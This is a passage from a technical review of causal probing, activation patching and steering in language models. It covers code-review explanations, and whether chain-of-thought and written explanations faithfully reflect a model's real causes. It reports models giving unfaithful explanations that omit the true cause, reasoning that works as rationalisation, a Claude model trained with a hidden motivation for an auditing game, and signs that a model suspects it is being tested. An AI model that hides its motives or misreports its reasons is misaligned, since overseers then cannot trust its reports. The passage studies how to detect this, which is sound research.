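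Khorasani and colleagues also state that they evaluated HDMI only with validation probes on the altered activation, not on the text the model then produced. Their scores therefore measure how well HDMI changes an encoding. Causal probing also requires comparing outputs as a last step. Even then, a change in the two tokens HDMI targets would be weak evidence.

A few of their examples come closer to testing whether the model uses the information in its activations. They extended HDMI to edit longer texts, and in one example it changed "his" to "her" in "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag". The next sentence began with "She", which they interpret as a sign that the activation now encoded a different gender. But "her" was already in the text, and the model could have taken the gender from there.

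Intervening at an earlier layer would make the test more meaningful, because the altered activation would have to pass through the model's remaining computation, but it would not remove the problem entirely. Emneby and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues' warning that pushing activations to values that never occur naturally can activate pathways the model never uses. They reduced this risk in their own experiment by copying only values the model had computed for a real person's name.

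Better evidence comes from finding the same direction with two independent methods. Emneby and colleagues also used Distributed Alignment Search, which, like HDMI, finds a direction by optimising the output. They remark that its success at changing the output is unsurprising. But their best penalised probe, fitted to birth years, pointed within about 26 degrees of the same direction. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart. The two methods were not completely independent, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty by its effect on the output.

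A similar comparison for HDMI could use a probe trained on the subject's number at an earlier layer. Another test could alter the activation for "boy" and check words that HDMI had not targeted, such as a later "he" or "they". Controls using random directions of the same size and unrelated pairs of tokens would show how much of the effect would come from any strong change to the activation.

With the brake-controller tool, an engineer could use HDMI at the final layer to push the verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe". A strong enough push would succeed whether the model had relied on the missing check, the comment or the retrieved rule, so its success would not show which one the model had used.

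### From grammar to code

The definitions of completeness and selectivity should work for code, because they require only labelled examples and probes, but the scores are unlikely to be the same. On the same grammar task, AlterRep's reliability ranged from 0.83 on BERT to 0.49 on Pythia-70M, and FGSM was less reliable than AlterRep on two models and more reliable on the third. Since the ranking of the two methods changed between models on the same task, it may not hold for a different kind of property.

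Properties of code are also harder to probe. Whether a subject is singular or plural usually depends on one word, but whether memcpy can overflow a buffer depends on the buffer's size, the possible values of len and every check between the function's entry and the copy. Some of that information may be in another file. A probe is likely to read such a property less accurately. Khorasani and colleagues found that the accuracy of the intervention probes dropped to about 70% on a few grammar tasks with Pythia-70M, and the methods that relied on those probes became unstable.

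Selectivity also needs more work. Canby and colleagues checked only one untargeted property, and about 83% of their sentences had no noun in the relevant position. For the brake controller, an engineer would want to check that changing "unchecked" to "checked" did not also alter how the model encodes the warning comment, the function's name or the presence of an if statement. The validation data should again include defective functions without comments and safe functions with them.

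A review tool's verdict may also come after several sentences of reasoning, whereas the grammar tests measure only the next-token prediction. Davies and Khakzar note that later layers can often recover a property that an intervention removed from an earlier one. A model that writes a long report has even more opportunities to recover it, because it can draw on the unaltered activations for the code at every token. An intervention at one position might therefore fail to change the verdict even if the model relies on the missing check.

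One advantage of code is that running a program gives exact labels. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a small language whose programs move a robot around a grid. They trained a model on programs together with the robot's starting and final positions, but never showed it the positions in between. They then trained probes to read those positions from the model's activations.

To separate what the model had learned from what the probe had learned, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on positions calculated with different meanings for the commands. They required the alternative meanings to be at least as easy for a probe to learn as the real ones. If the real positions are still easier to read, some of the information must come from the model. They conclude that the model had learned to represent the hidden positions. Their experiment does not show that the model uses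 those positions to choose the next command. Showing that would take an intervention of the kind researchers have also tried on code models.

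## Interventions inside models that read and write code

Jin and Rinard had tried giving commands new meanings in an earlier experiment, first released in 2023 and described in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random robot programs. Each example gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. As it wrote, they used probes on its activations to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle lay ahead.

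The table compares these probes with ones that Jin and Rinard trained on the same activations but with two sets of changed meanings.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always read the changed meanings less accurately, which again suggests that the information is in the model. But the evidence is the gap between the columns, and the most accurate probe has the smallest gaps, probably because it can compute more by itself. A small drop for the swapped commands is also unsurprising, since the new path is usually a mirror image of the robot's real path.

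Jin and Rinard call their method a semantic probing intervention, but it intervenes on the meaning of the commands and leaves the activations alone.

### Activation patching

Activation patching does change the activations. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes:

1. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations.
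2. The researcher runs it on a destination prompt that differs in one small respect, such as a single word.
3. The researcher repeats the second run, but replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one.
4. The remaining layers process the result, and the researcher measures how far the output has moved towards the source prompt's output.

Patching needs no probe, and the copied values are ones the model computed for a real prompt. But it replaces everything the activation encodes, so its selectivity depends on how closely the two prompts match. It is also slow. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that control robots, notes that each combination of layer and position needs another run. A 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore needs 16,000 runs.

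Abdelsalam and colleagues used patching to study what happens when a comment or name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first function of each set, the words and the code agree. The second changes a word, such as "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, such as 0 to 1. Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original text, so every later token stays in the same position.

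The researchers asked four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the functions' outputs. The table shows how often the models were right.

| Model | Words and code agree | Misleading word | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

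The average drop was 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading words. But the drop overstates how often such conflicts would mislead these models in ordinary code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of functions only if at least one of the four models answered correctly when the words and code agreed and followed the words when they conflicted. That rule alone guarantees such an error in at least a quarter of the comparisons.

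The models also wrote unit tests, with three assertions for each function. Conflicts lowered the assertions' pass rate by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Up to 15% of the assertions used an input for which the words and the code imply the same answer. A developer who ran such an assertion would see it pass and learn nothing about the conflict.

### Where the conflict affects the answer

To measure the effect of a patch, Abdelsalam and colleagues compared the logits of two candidate answers, one for each version of the function. If m is the difference between the two logits, then

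recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

Suppose m is 2 for the source prompt and −3 for the destination prompt, and a patch raises the destination prompt's m to 1. Recovery is then 4/5, or 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the preference all the way to the source prompt's value.

The table gives the median layer at which each kind of token had its strongest effect, and the median recovery there. Intermediate tokens count only if their recovery reached 0.3.

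| Token | Predicting outputs: layer | Recovery | Writing tests: layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens in the prompt | 10–11 | 0.52 | 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Tokens in the partly written test | – | – | 11–13 | 0.54 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 | 27 or 31 | 1.00 |

The scores near 1 were almost inevitable. The two prompts differ only in the changed text, so copying that text's activations at a very early layer is nearly the same as editing the prompt. At the final layer, the last token's activation alone determines the next token.

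The intermediate tokens are more informative. With Qwen2.5 7B, for example, changing "even" to "odd" affected the answer partly through the activation for a 0 in the code. The code had not changed, so the model must have combined information from the misleading word with its representation of the 0. Such tokens were rare, and half of the 720 patching comparisons for output prediction had at most one.

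When the models wrote tests, the conflict also affected the expected value through the activations for the part of the assertion they had already written. The same could happen in a review tool that reasons before giving its verdict.

Patching shows which activations can change an answer, but Abdelsalam and colleagues did not trace the components that produced those activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a site can be important even if the model implements the relevant ability elsewhere. The site may only pass on the result. Patching results also depend on how researchers construct the contrasting prompts and measure the output.

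For the brake controller, an engineer could compare a version containing "if (len > 8) return;" with one containing "if (len > 9) return;". The first is safe, but the second lets a nine-byte message overflow the eight-byte buffer. If copying activations from the safe version into the model's run on the unsafe one moves the verdict towards "safe", the model is using the limit in the check. A similar pair could test the comment, with "TODO: unsafe" in one version and "TODO: rename" in the other, as long as both have the same number of tokens.

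The original defect is harder to study this way, because adding a missing check shifts the position of every later token. Conflicts spread over several files would be even harder to study. Abdelsalam and colleagues warn that larger programs often lack cleanly matched pairs, so their design may not transfer directly to such programs.

### Probe accuracy and causal effect

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared what probes can detect in a model with what affects the code it writes. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers per Python task, sometimes with an instruction to include a vulnerability. The static analyser CodeQL labelled the answers, which gave 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs covering five types of weakness.

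Probes on whole layers separated safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. Yan and Yao then examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. They ranked the model's 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) by probe accuracy. For each type of weakness, they set the outputs of the top 256 heads to zero, one head at a time.

They measured how this changed the model's preference for the safe program:

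margin = L(safe program) − L(vulnerable program)

effect = margin with the head set to zero − normal margin

Here L is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of a program. A negative effect means the head normally favours the safe program. The Spearman correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect never exceeded 0.072 in absolute value. The most influential head for each weakness ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy.

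Yan and Yao's correlation is a weak test of their conclusion that probe rank does not predict causal influence. It uses signed effects, which are negative for heads that favour safe code and positive for heads that favour vulnerable code. If accurate probes identified strong heads of both kinds, the opposite signs could cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Correlating probe rank with the absolute size of the effect would test this more directly.

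Yan and Yao tested only the top 256 heads, which also limits the conclusion. If the other 768 had little effect, probe accuracy would be useful for finding influential heads, even if it could not rank the best ones. But the most influential head in the model may be one they never tested.

Setting a head to zero could have a large effect because of unrelated damage, as with erasing a property. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other heads may compensate when only one is missing. Yan and Yao acknowledge that they did not measure interactions between heads, and suggest replacing the zeros with values from contrasting runs.

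The probe ranking is also unreliable for some weaknesses. For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy. For three other weaknesses, Yan and Yao had only about 400 pairs for training and validating the probes. They held back a fifth of these for validation, so chance alone could move a probe's accuracy by around four percentage points, enough to reorder many heads.

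The experiment shows that engineers should not assume that the heads with the highest probe accuracy control the output. It does not establish how closely a head's probe accuracy is related to its influence on the output across the whole model.

### Steering towards safe code

Yan and Yao also tested whether they could make the model write safer code. They averaged a head's activations over safe programs, subtracted the average over vulnerable ones, and added the resulting direction v while the model wrote:

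new activation = old activation + α · v / σ

σ is the normal spread of the activation's values, and α sets the strength. Researchers call this steering. Yan and Yao applied it to heads with high probe accuracy or to heads with a strong causal effect. A third method, DuoSteer, adds a second direction for functional correctness, at heads chosen for their effect on correctness.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable, and the second is the share that GPT-4.1 judged functionally correct.

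| Weakness | No steering | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by effect | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% / 72.9% | 34.3% / 77.1% | 27.1% / 54.3% | 30.0% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 90.2% | 52.9% / 90.2% | 17.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% / 25.5% | 45.1% / 25.5% | 33.3% / 9.8% | 37.2% / 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% / 41.2% | 9.8% / 55.2% | 7.8% / 60.8% | 7.8% / 60.8% |
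| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% / 58.8% | 23.5% / 70.6% | 19.6% / 54.9% | 0.0% / 94.1% |

Choosing heads by effect reduced vulnerabilities by about 21 points on average, compared with 9 for heads chosen by probe, but it often made the programs less correct. Yan and Yao compute a combined score, which multiplies the correctness rate by the share of programs without a detected vulnerability. Heads chosen by probe scored higher for three of the five weaknesses.

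Yan and Yao chose the DuoSteer settings in the table using the same 51 to 70 questions per weakness on which they report the results. When they chose settings on separate data, DuoSteer still improved the combined score for four of the five weaknesses. The size of the gain also depends on how the model selects tokens. For unsafe deserialisation, the combined score with steering was 94.1 when the model always selected the most likely token. With the usual random sampling, it was 39.6 with steering and 9.7 without.

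DuoSteer also improved the combined score for each of the five weaknesses on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, also looked for a security direction in other languages. They showed models a secure and an insecure version of the same snippet and compared the activations for choosing each one. In the five models with reported figures, the directions for Python and C++ had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. This is encouraging for applying results from Python to C code such as the brake controller.

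Adding the direction at layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B changed many of its choices between snippets. Pushing the model towards insecure code was easier than towards secure code.

Wendlinger and colleagues also conclude that models are often aware of a vulnerability while they write it. Their evidence is that activations for insecure code tend to point away from the security direction. One example is a function that hashed passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. But this result may reflect the name "MD5", which often appears in insecure examples, rather than a judgment by the model that the function is unsafe.

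As with HDMI, successful steering does not show that the model relies on the same direction when nobody intervenes. These experiments also concern writing code, and a model may use different information when it reviews someone else's code.

### Predicting and changing correctness

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, for signs that its solutions to short Python problems would work. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property.

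One feature predicted incorrect programs only weakly and would make a poor alarm, though Tahimic and Cheng call it reliable. Its F1 score was 0.821, but the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a detector that flagged every program would also score about 0.82. The feature flagged nearly every program, catching 98.5% of the incorrect ones with a precision of 70.3%. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random incorrect program as more suspicious than a random correct one, was only about 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5.

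Tahimic and Cheng intervened on a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs. Strengthening it repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's normal success rate, that would repair about 28 of every 1,000 programs and break about 44.

They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write this feature's direction into its activations. That broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature. Without the direction, the model often produced only comments or nothing. The direction matters for writing code, but the result does not show that it represents correctness. Strengthening the feature mainly raised the probability of formatting tokens such as spaces and tabs, which any program needs.

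In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how features influence one another by building an attribution graph for each line that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote. The graph's nodes include features and input tokens, and its arrows represent estimates of how much each node contributed to later ones. Arrows that lead to the output show which features supported the model's choice of the next token. The approach extends a method from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* for checking chains of thought.

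A separate classifier then predicted from the graph's size and shape whether the line was correct. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while the other methods that He and colleagues tried never exceeded 0.60. Even so, catching 95% of the incorrect Python lines would mean flagging 78% of the correct ones too. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored between 0.53 and 0.62, so most of what it learned did not transfer.

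The labels may also have made the task easier. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as incorrect too, so later lines are more likely to be labeled incorrect. Graphs for later lines also cover more text and should tend to contain more features, so the classifier may have partly learned how far into the program a line was. That would also help explain why its AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. Comparing it with a classifier given only the line number would test this.

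He and colleagues describe a model that wrote "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid - 1" in a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which a value could lie. The mistake can make the program loop forever. Setting one feature to zero made the model write the correct line.

This is good evidence that the feature affected that line. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but one repair does not establish that interpretation. They mention other successful repairs without reporting how many they attempted, how often the attempts failed, or whether suppressing unrelated features would also have worked. The finding that the graphs can predict errors is separate from the repair of this error and is supported by much more data.

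### From a cause to an explanation

The strongest causal evidence in this work concerns short Python functions. A misleading word can change a model's answer through a few identifiable activations, and steering certain attention heads can make some vulnerabilities much rarer. Nobody has yet traced how a model decides that realistic C code is unsafe.

The models are also small. Apart from Jin and Rinard's, they range from about 2 billion parameters to the 16 billion of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the largest that Wendlinger and colleagues used. Wendlinger and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models because researchers have found similar concepts in models of different sizes. Yan and Yao leave open whether their pattern of influential heads persists at 70 or 405 billion parameters. Their method also needs access to the activations of individual heads, which public interfaces to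 closed models do not provide. A company that sells a review tool built on a closed model would need the model developer's help to run these experiments.

None of these researchers asked a model to explain its output and then compared the explanation with the cause they had found. If an engineer patches activations in the brake-controller tool and finds that those for "unsafe" in the comment determine its verdict, the engineer has learned what caused the verdict, but not whether the tool's explanation is accurate. To judge that, the engineer must also work out which influences the explanation claims and test whether the missing length check had any effect of its own.

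The explanation may have different causes from the verdict. The model might flag the function because of the comment and detect the missing check only when it generates the explanation. A patch that removed the comment's influence could then reverse the verdict while leaving the model able to describe the missing check. An engineer who measured only the verdict would miss this, so a test of the explanation has to record how the intervention changes both the verdict and the explanation.

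## Using causal probing to judge a written explanation

Le and Le recommend causal probing but do not describe how to translate the sentences of an explanation into an intervention, which changes a list of numbers. The methods covered so far suggest a procedure, but it requires several choices that can determine the result.

### From a sentence to an intervention

1. The engineer turns a sentence of the explanation into a property with definite values. "The function never checks the message's length" becomes a property that is either "checked" or "unchecked".
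2. The engineer uses labelled functions to find where the model encodes this property, and settles on a layer and a set of tokens.
3. The engineer changes the encoding to the other value and leaves the prompt alone.
4. The engineer checks the quality of the change, including its completeness, its selectivity and its size.
5. The engineer measures how the verdict and the explanation change.
6. The engineer does the same for rival causes that the explanation leaves out, and for a control edit that carries no information about any of them.

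The engineer should choose which layer to intervene on before looking at any effect on the verdict. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there is only a search for a favourable result.

The control edit should come from the same procedure as the real one. The engineer shuffles the labels "checked" and "unchecked" among the training functions, fits a new direction to them and edits the activation along it. Any effect of this edit comes from the procedure, because the direction has nothing to do with length checks. The comparison is

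control share = |effect of the control edit| / |effect of the real edit|

Eftekharizadeh accepts a result only if the upper end of the 95% interval for this share is below 0.5. The two edits must also be of similar size. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes, because erasing a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it.

### Applying the steps to the brake controller

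The brake-controller tool's explanation names the missing length check, but the comment "TODO: unsafe" or the retrieved rule could instead have caused the tool's output. The engineer needs eight labelled versions of each function, covering every combination of the three factors being present or absent, so that a probe for one cannot succeed by detecting another.

Suppose the edits give these invented results.

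| Encoding changed | Average probability of "vulnerable" | Effect | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | – | – |
| Length from "unchecked" to "checked" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Comment from "present" to "absent" | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Rule from "present" to "absent" | 0.93 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| Control edit | 0.92 | 0.04 | – |

The comment strongly affects the verdict, and the control edit cannot account for this effect. The explanation never mentions the comment, so it leaves out the main cause of the verdict and is unfaithful.

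The result for the length check is weaker evidence because the verdict may not depend on the check, or the edit may have missed the form of it that the model uses. One test is to keep the edit in place and ask the model whether the function checks the length. If the model answers "yes" but still reports an overflow, the edit reached something the model uses to answer questions about the check, and the verdict probably doesn't depend on the check. If the model still answers "no", the edit probably failed.

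Other results would lead to other conclusions. The table assumes that both edits passed their quality checks.

| Length changed to "checked" | Comment changed to "absent" | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays | The explanation names a real cause |
| Verdict stays | Verdict changes | The explanation omits the main cause |
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The model needed both, and the explanation gives only one |
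| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | Either is enough alone, the rule was decisive, or the edits missed what the model uses |

Even the result in the first row does not show that the model based its explanation on the real cause. It may have given the usual reason for flagging a call to memcpy, which happened to be correct. The explanation would still be faithful in this case, but an engineer could not assume that the next one would be.

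### Whether the cause reaches the explanation

Eftekharizadeh tested for this connection by planting a cause in 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The planted cause was an added sentence in which an unnamed expert endorsed a wrong option. It made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, changed its answer on 29.7% of the questions.

Each model then completed the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in less than 2% of cases for three of the four models and in 6.4% for Qwen3-8B, so they usually omitted a cause that often determined the answer.

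But an explanation may not mention the expert even if the expert's opinion influenced how the model wrote it. To test for this influence, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and changed which wrong option the expert endorsed. Three kinds of internal test each produced apparent evidence of it, and each had its own control.

| Test | Promising result | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the few components that carry the effect | On one set of questions, they carried 2.42 times as much as random components | On another set the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0 |
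| Copy activations from the answering run into the explaining run | The output moved by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different endorsed option moved it by 0.189 |
| Edit the direction that encodes the endorsed option | In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the option well (R² of 0.95) and the edit had a clear effect | A direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |

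The copying test is a useful warning for anyone who uses activation patching. Inserting an activation from another run moved the output by almost the same amount whichever option the expert had endorsed, so the movement gave no information about the expert's opinion.

In the editing test, Eftekharizadeh also tried random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations. The real direction clearly outperformed them, so using this weaker control alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Only the comparison with shuffled labels showed that most of the real direction's effect came from the fitting procedure.

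In the two Qwen models, the edits had either no detectable effect or about 0.01% of the effect of actually changing the sentence. Llama-3.2-1B passed the editing test for one type of edit, but that could be because the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones.

The explanations may still have depended on the expert's sentence, despite these results. Even the largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the sentence. But the edit altered only one token's activation, along one direction, in one of the model's first layers. The expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, so a model could still have used it when explaining its answer. Eftekharizadeh accepts that a failed test leaves causal influence "not established" rather than ruled out. In the brake-controller tool, too, an edit would have to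 cover every token that carries information about the comment.

The experiment also shows why the engineer should measure probabilities as well as text. In Qwen3-1.7B, the edits had no effect on the written explanation in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements, because a small shift in probabilities rarely changes which word is most likely.

### Concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer

A chain of thought comes before the verdict, so researchers can compare what the model computes with and without it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* for five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions on logic, science and school mathematics.

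Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the answer into features, and identified the features that were active both times. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

Δp = P(answer | normal activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

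A large Δp means the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of faithfulness.

The controls were good. Removing either the same number of other active features or other features with a similar combined contribution had almost no effect. However, removing the shared features had nearly as much effect as removing an equal number of the strongest features. If those two sets largely overlap, the experiment cannot show whether a feature matters because the reasoning shares it or because it is strong.

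Overlap alone predicted Δp poorly. When the two runs used features in an unusually similar way, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. A tool that compared activations without changing any would therefore provide little evidence about what caused the answer.

Δp has a larger problem as a test of explanations, because calculating it doesn't involve reading the chain of thought. Suppose a feature for "a comment warns of danger" is active in the brake-controller tool both with and without its reasoning, and determines the verdict both times. Δp would be high, and Wang and colleagues would count this as faithful, even if the reasoning discussed only the length check. They found a milder version of this problem in a question about Chinese folk art, where some features with a strong effect on the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

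A stricter version would sort the shared features by whether the chain of thought mentions them, remove each group separately and compare the effects. This would need reliable feature labels. In the folk-art example, one label was "formal academic or examination-style text", which would be hard to match to any step of an argument.

Δp also varies by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the average over all layers or the value at the best layer. The average is safer, because choosing the best layer after seeing the results is the kind of search that Eftekharizadeh warns against.

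Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also looked inside models, but they intervened on the written steps and only observed the activations. They inserted an error into one step, deleted the later steps and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

fall = 100 × (margin with the original steps − margin with the error) / |margin with the original steps|

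The margin is the difference between the logits of the correct answer and the best wrong one. On school mathematics, the average margin fell by more than 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On a logic task, it rose by 52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma favoured the correct answer more strongly with the altered reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on this task was a rationalisation. But the altered reasoning was also shorter, so some of the increase may have come from removing text that distracted the model.

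The effect of an error usually peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and Ye and colleagues describe later steps as having little influence. A late peak is unsurprising in arithmetic because a late step often contains most of the answer.

Their internal measurements mainly show why observation isn't enough. On a bracket-matching task, Gemma solved none of the problems, even though probes could read the number of open brackets from its activations with 82% accuracy.

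### Where the inference can fail

The first possible mistake is misreading the explanation, which can happen before anyone examines the model's activations. "The function never checks the message's length" could mean that the code never compares len with anything, or that it never compares len with the size of the buffer. If the buffer holds only 32 bytes, a function containing "if (len > 64) return;" fits the second meaning but not the first. If every labelled function has either a correct check or none, both meanings fit all the labels, and the probe may have learned the wrong one. Adding functions with incorrect limits would distinguish the two. Some sentences, such as "This code handles memory unsafely", are too vague to test at all.

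The altered activation may also be one the model never produces. Makelov and colleagues warned that such an activation can change the output through a dormant pathway.

An invented activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 if the function checks the length and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real function, but the later layers would lean towards "safe" if it ever rose. A safe function therefore has the activation (1, 0) and an unsafe one has (−1, 0). Suppose a researcher searches for a direction that changes the verdict and finds the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2. Copying the safe function's value along this direction into the unsafe function's activation gives

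h′ = h + (u · h_safe − u · h)u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has risen to 1, so the verdict moves towards "safe". The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses its information about the length check.

Copying the whole activation exposes the mistake. The unsafe function's activation becomes (1, 0), which the model does produce for real functions, and the verdict stays the same. If copying along one direction changes the verdict but copying the whole activation does not, the engineer should suspect a dormant pathway.

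*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, counting an intervention only if the model was trained on the kind of altered state the intervention creates. Developers do not usually train models on edited activations, so most of the experiments described so far would fail this condition. Copying values from real runs is a practical compromise, but the example shows that these values can still form an unnatural combination.

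Sparse autoencoders add another source of error because converting an activation into features and back changes it, even if no feature is edited. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses the activation after this unedited conversion as its baseline. Only the difference from this baseline counts as the effect of an edit.

Compensation causes the opposite error, in which a real cause appears to have no effect. Suppose the brake-controller tool gives "vulnerable" an average probability of 0.96 before any edits, 0.95 after the engineer edits only the length check, 0.94 after editing only the comment, and 0.08 after editing both. Only the joint edit shows that either the length check or the comment was enough by itself to keep the probability high.

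Other parts of the model can also restore the property that the engineer changed. Editing more tokens and more layers makes this less likely, but larger edits disturb more unrelated information and produce less natural activations. The control edit has to grow by the same amount, or the comparison will be biased towards the property under test.

Finally, several causal accounts can fit the same data, a problem known as non-identifiability. Suppose changing "unchecked" to "checked" reverses the verdict. The model may first work out that the length is unchecked and then conclude that the function is vulnerable. Or the direction the engineer found may encode the conclusion itself, because the unchecked functions in the training data were also the ones the model considered vulnerable. Both accounts predict that the edit will reverse the verdict.

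A function with two defects could show whether an edit removes one belief or changes the model's conclusion directly. If the function copies data without checking its length and also reads freed memory, removing only the belief that the length is unchecked should leave the verdict at "vulnerable", and the model should report the freed memory instead. An edit to the conclusion itself should make the model call the function safe.

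Eftekharizadeh's experiment contains an ambiguity of this kind. When the expert endorses a different option, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer the model is explaining, and the design cannot show which change caused an effect. No set of experiments can exclude every alternative account, so an engineer has to state which ones the tests excluded.

### Translating activations into text

Causal probing tests only the causes the engineer has listed. A method that describes an activation in words could suggest causes nobody had thought of, and would give the engineer a second account to compare with the model's own explanation.

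Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a method from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The standard score is

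variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the gap is fundamental, because a description can be detailed enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For the brake controller, the description "worry about an overflow in C code" might be enough to rebuild an activation, but the reconstruction score would be the same whether the activation represented the programmer's warning, the model's own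 analysis or the retrieved rule.

This is more of a concern for code review because of how the training begins. The two copies first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty later keeps the descriptions close to that style. A description may therefore tend to summarise the code the model has read instead of giving the reason for its verdict.

The most direct evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from an auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data behind the motivation, identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even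 with other interpretability tools. The descriptions helped considerably, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Changing the prompts and steering the model moved this measure in the expected directions. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might encode something else that differs between tests and real use, such as artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, so again several explanations fit the same data.

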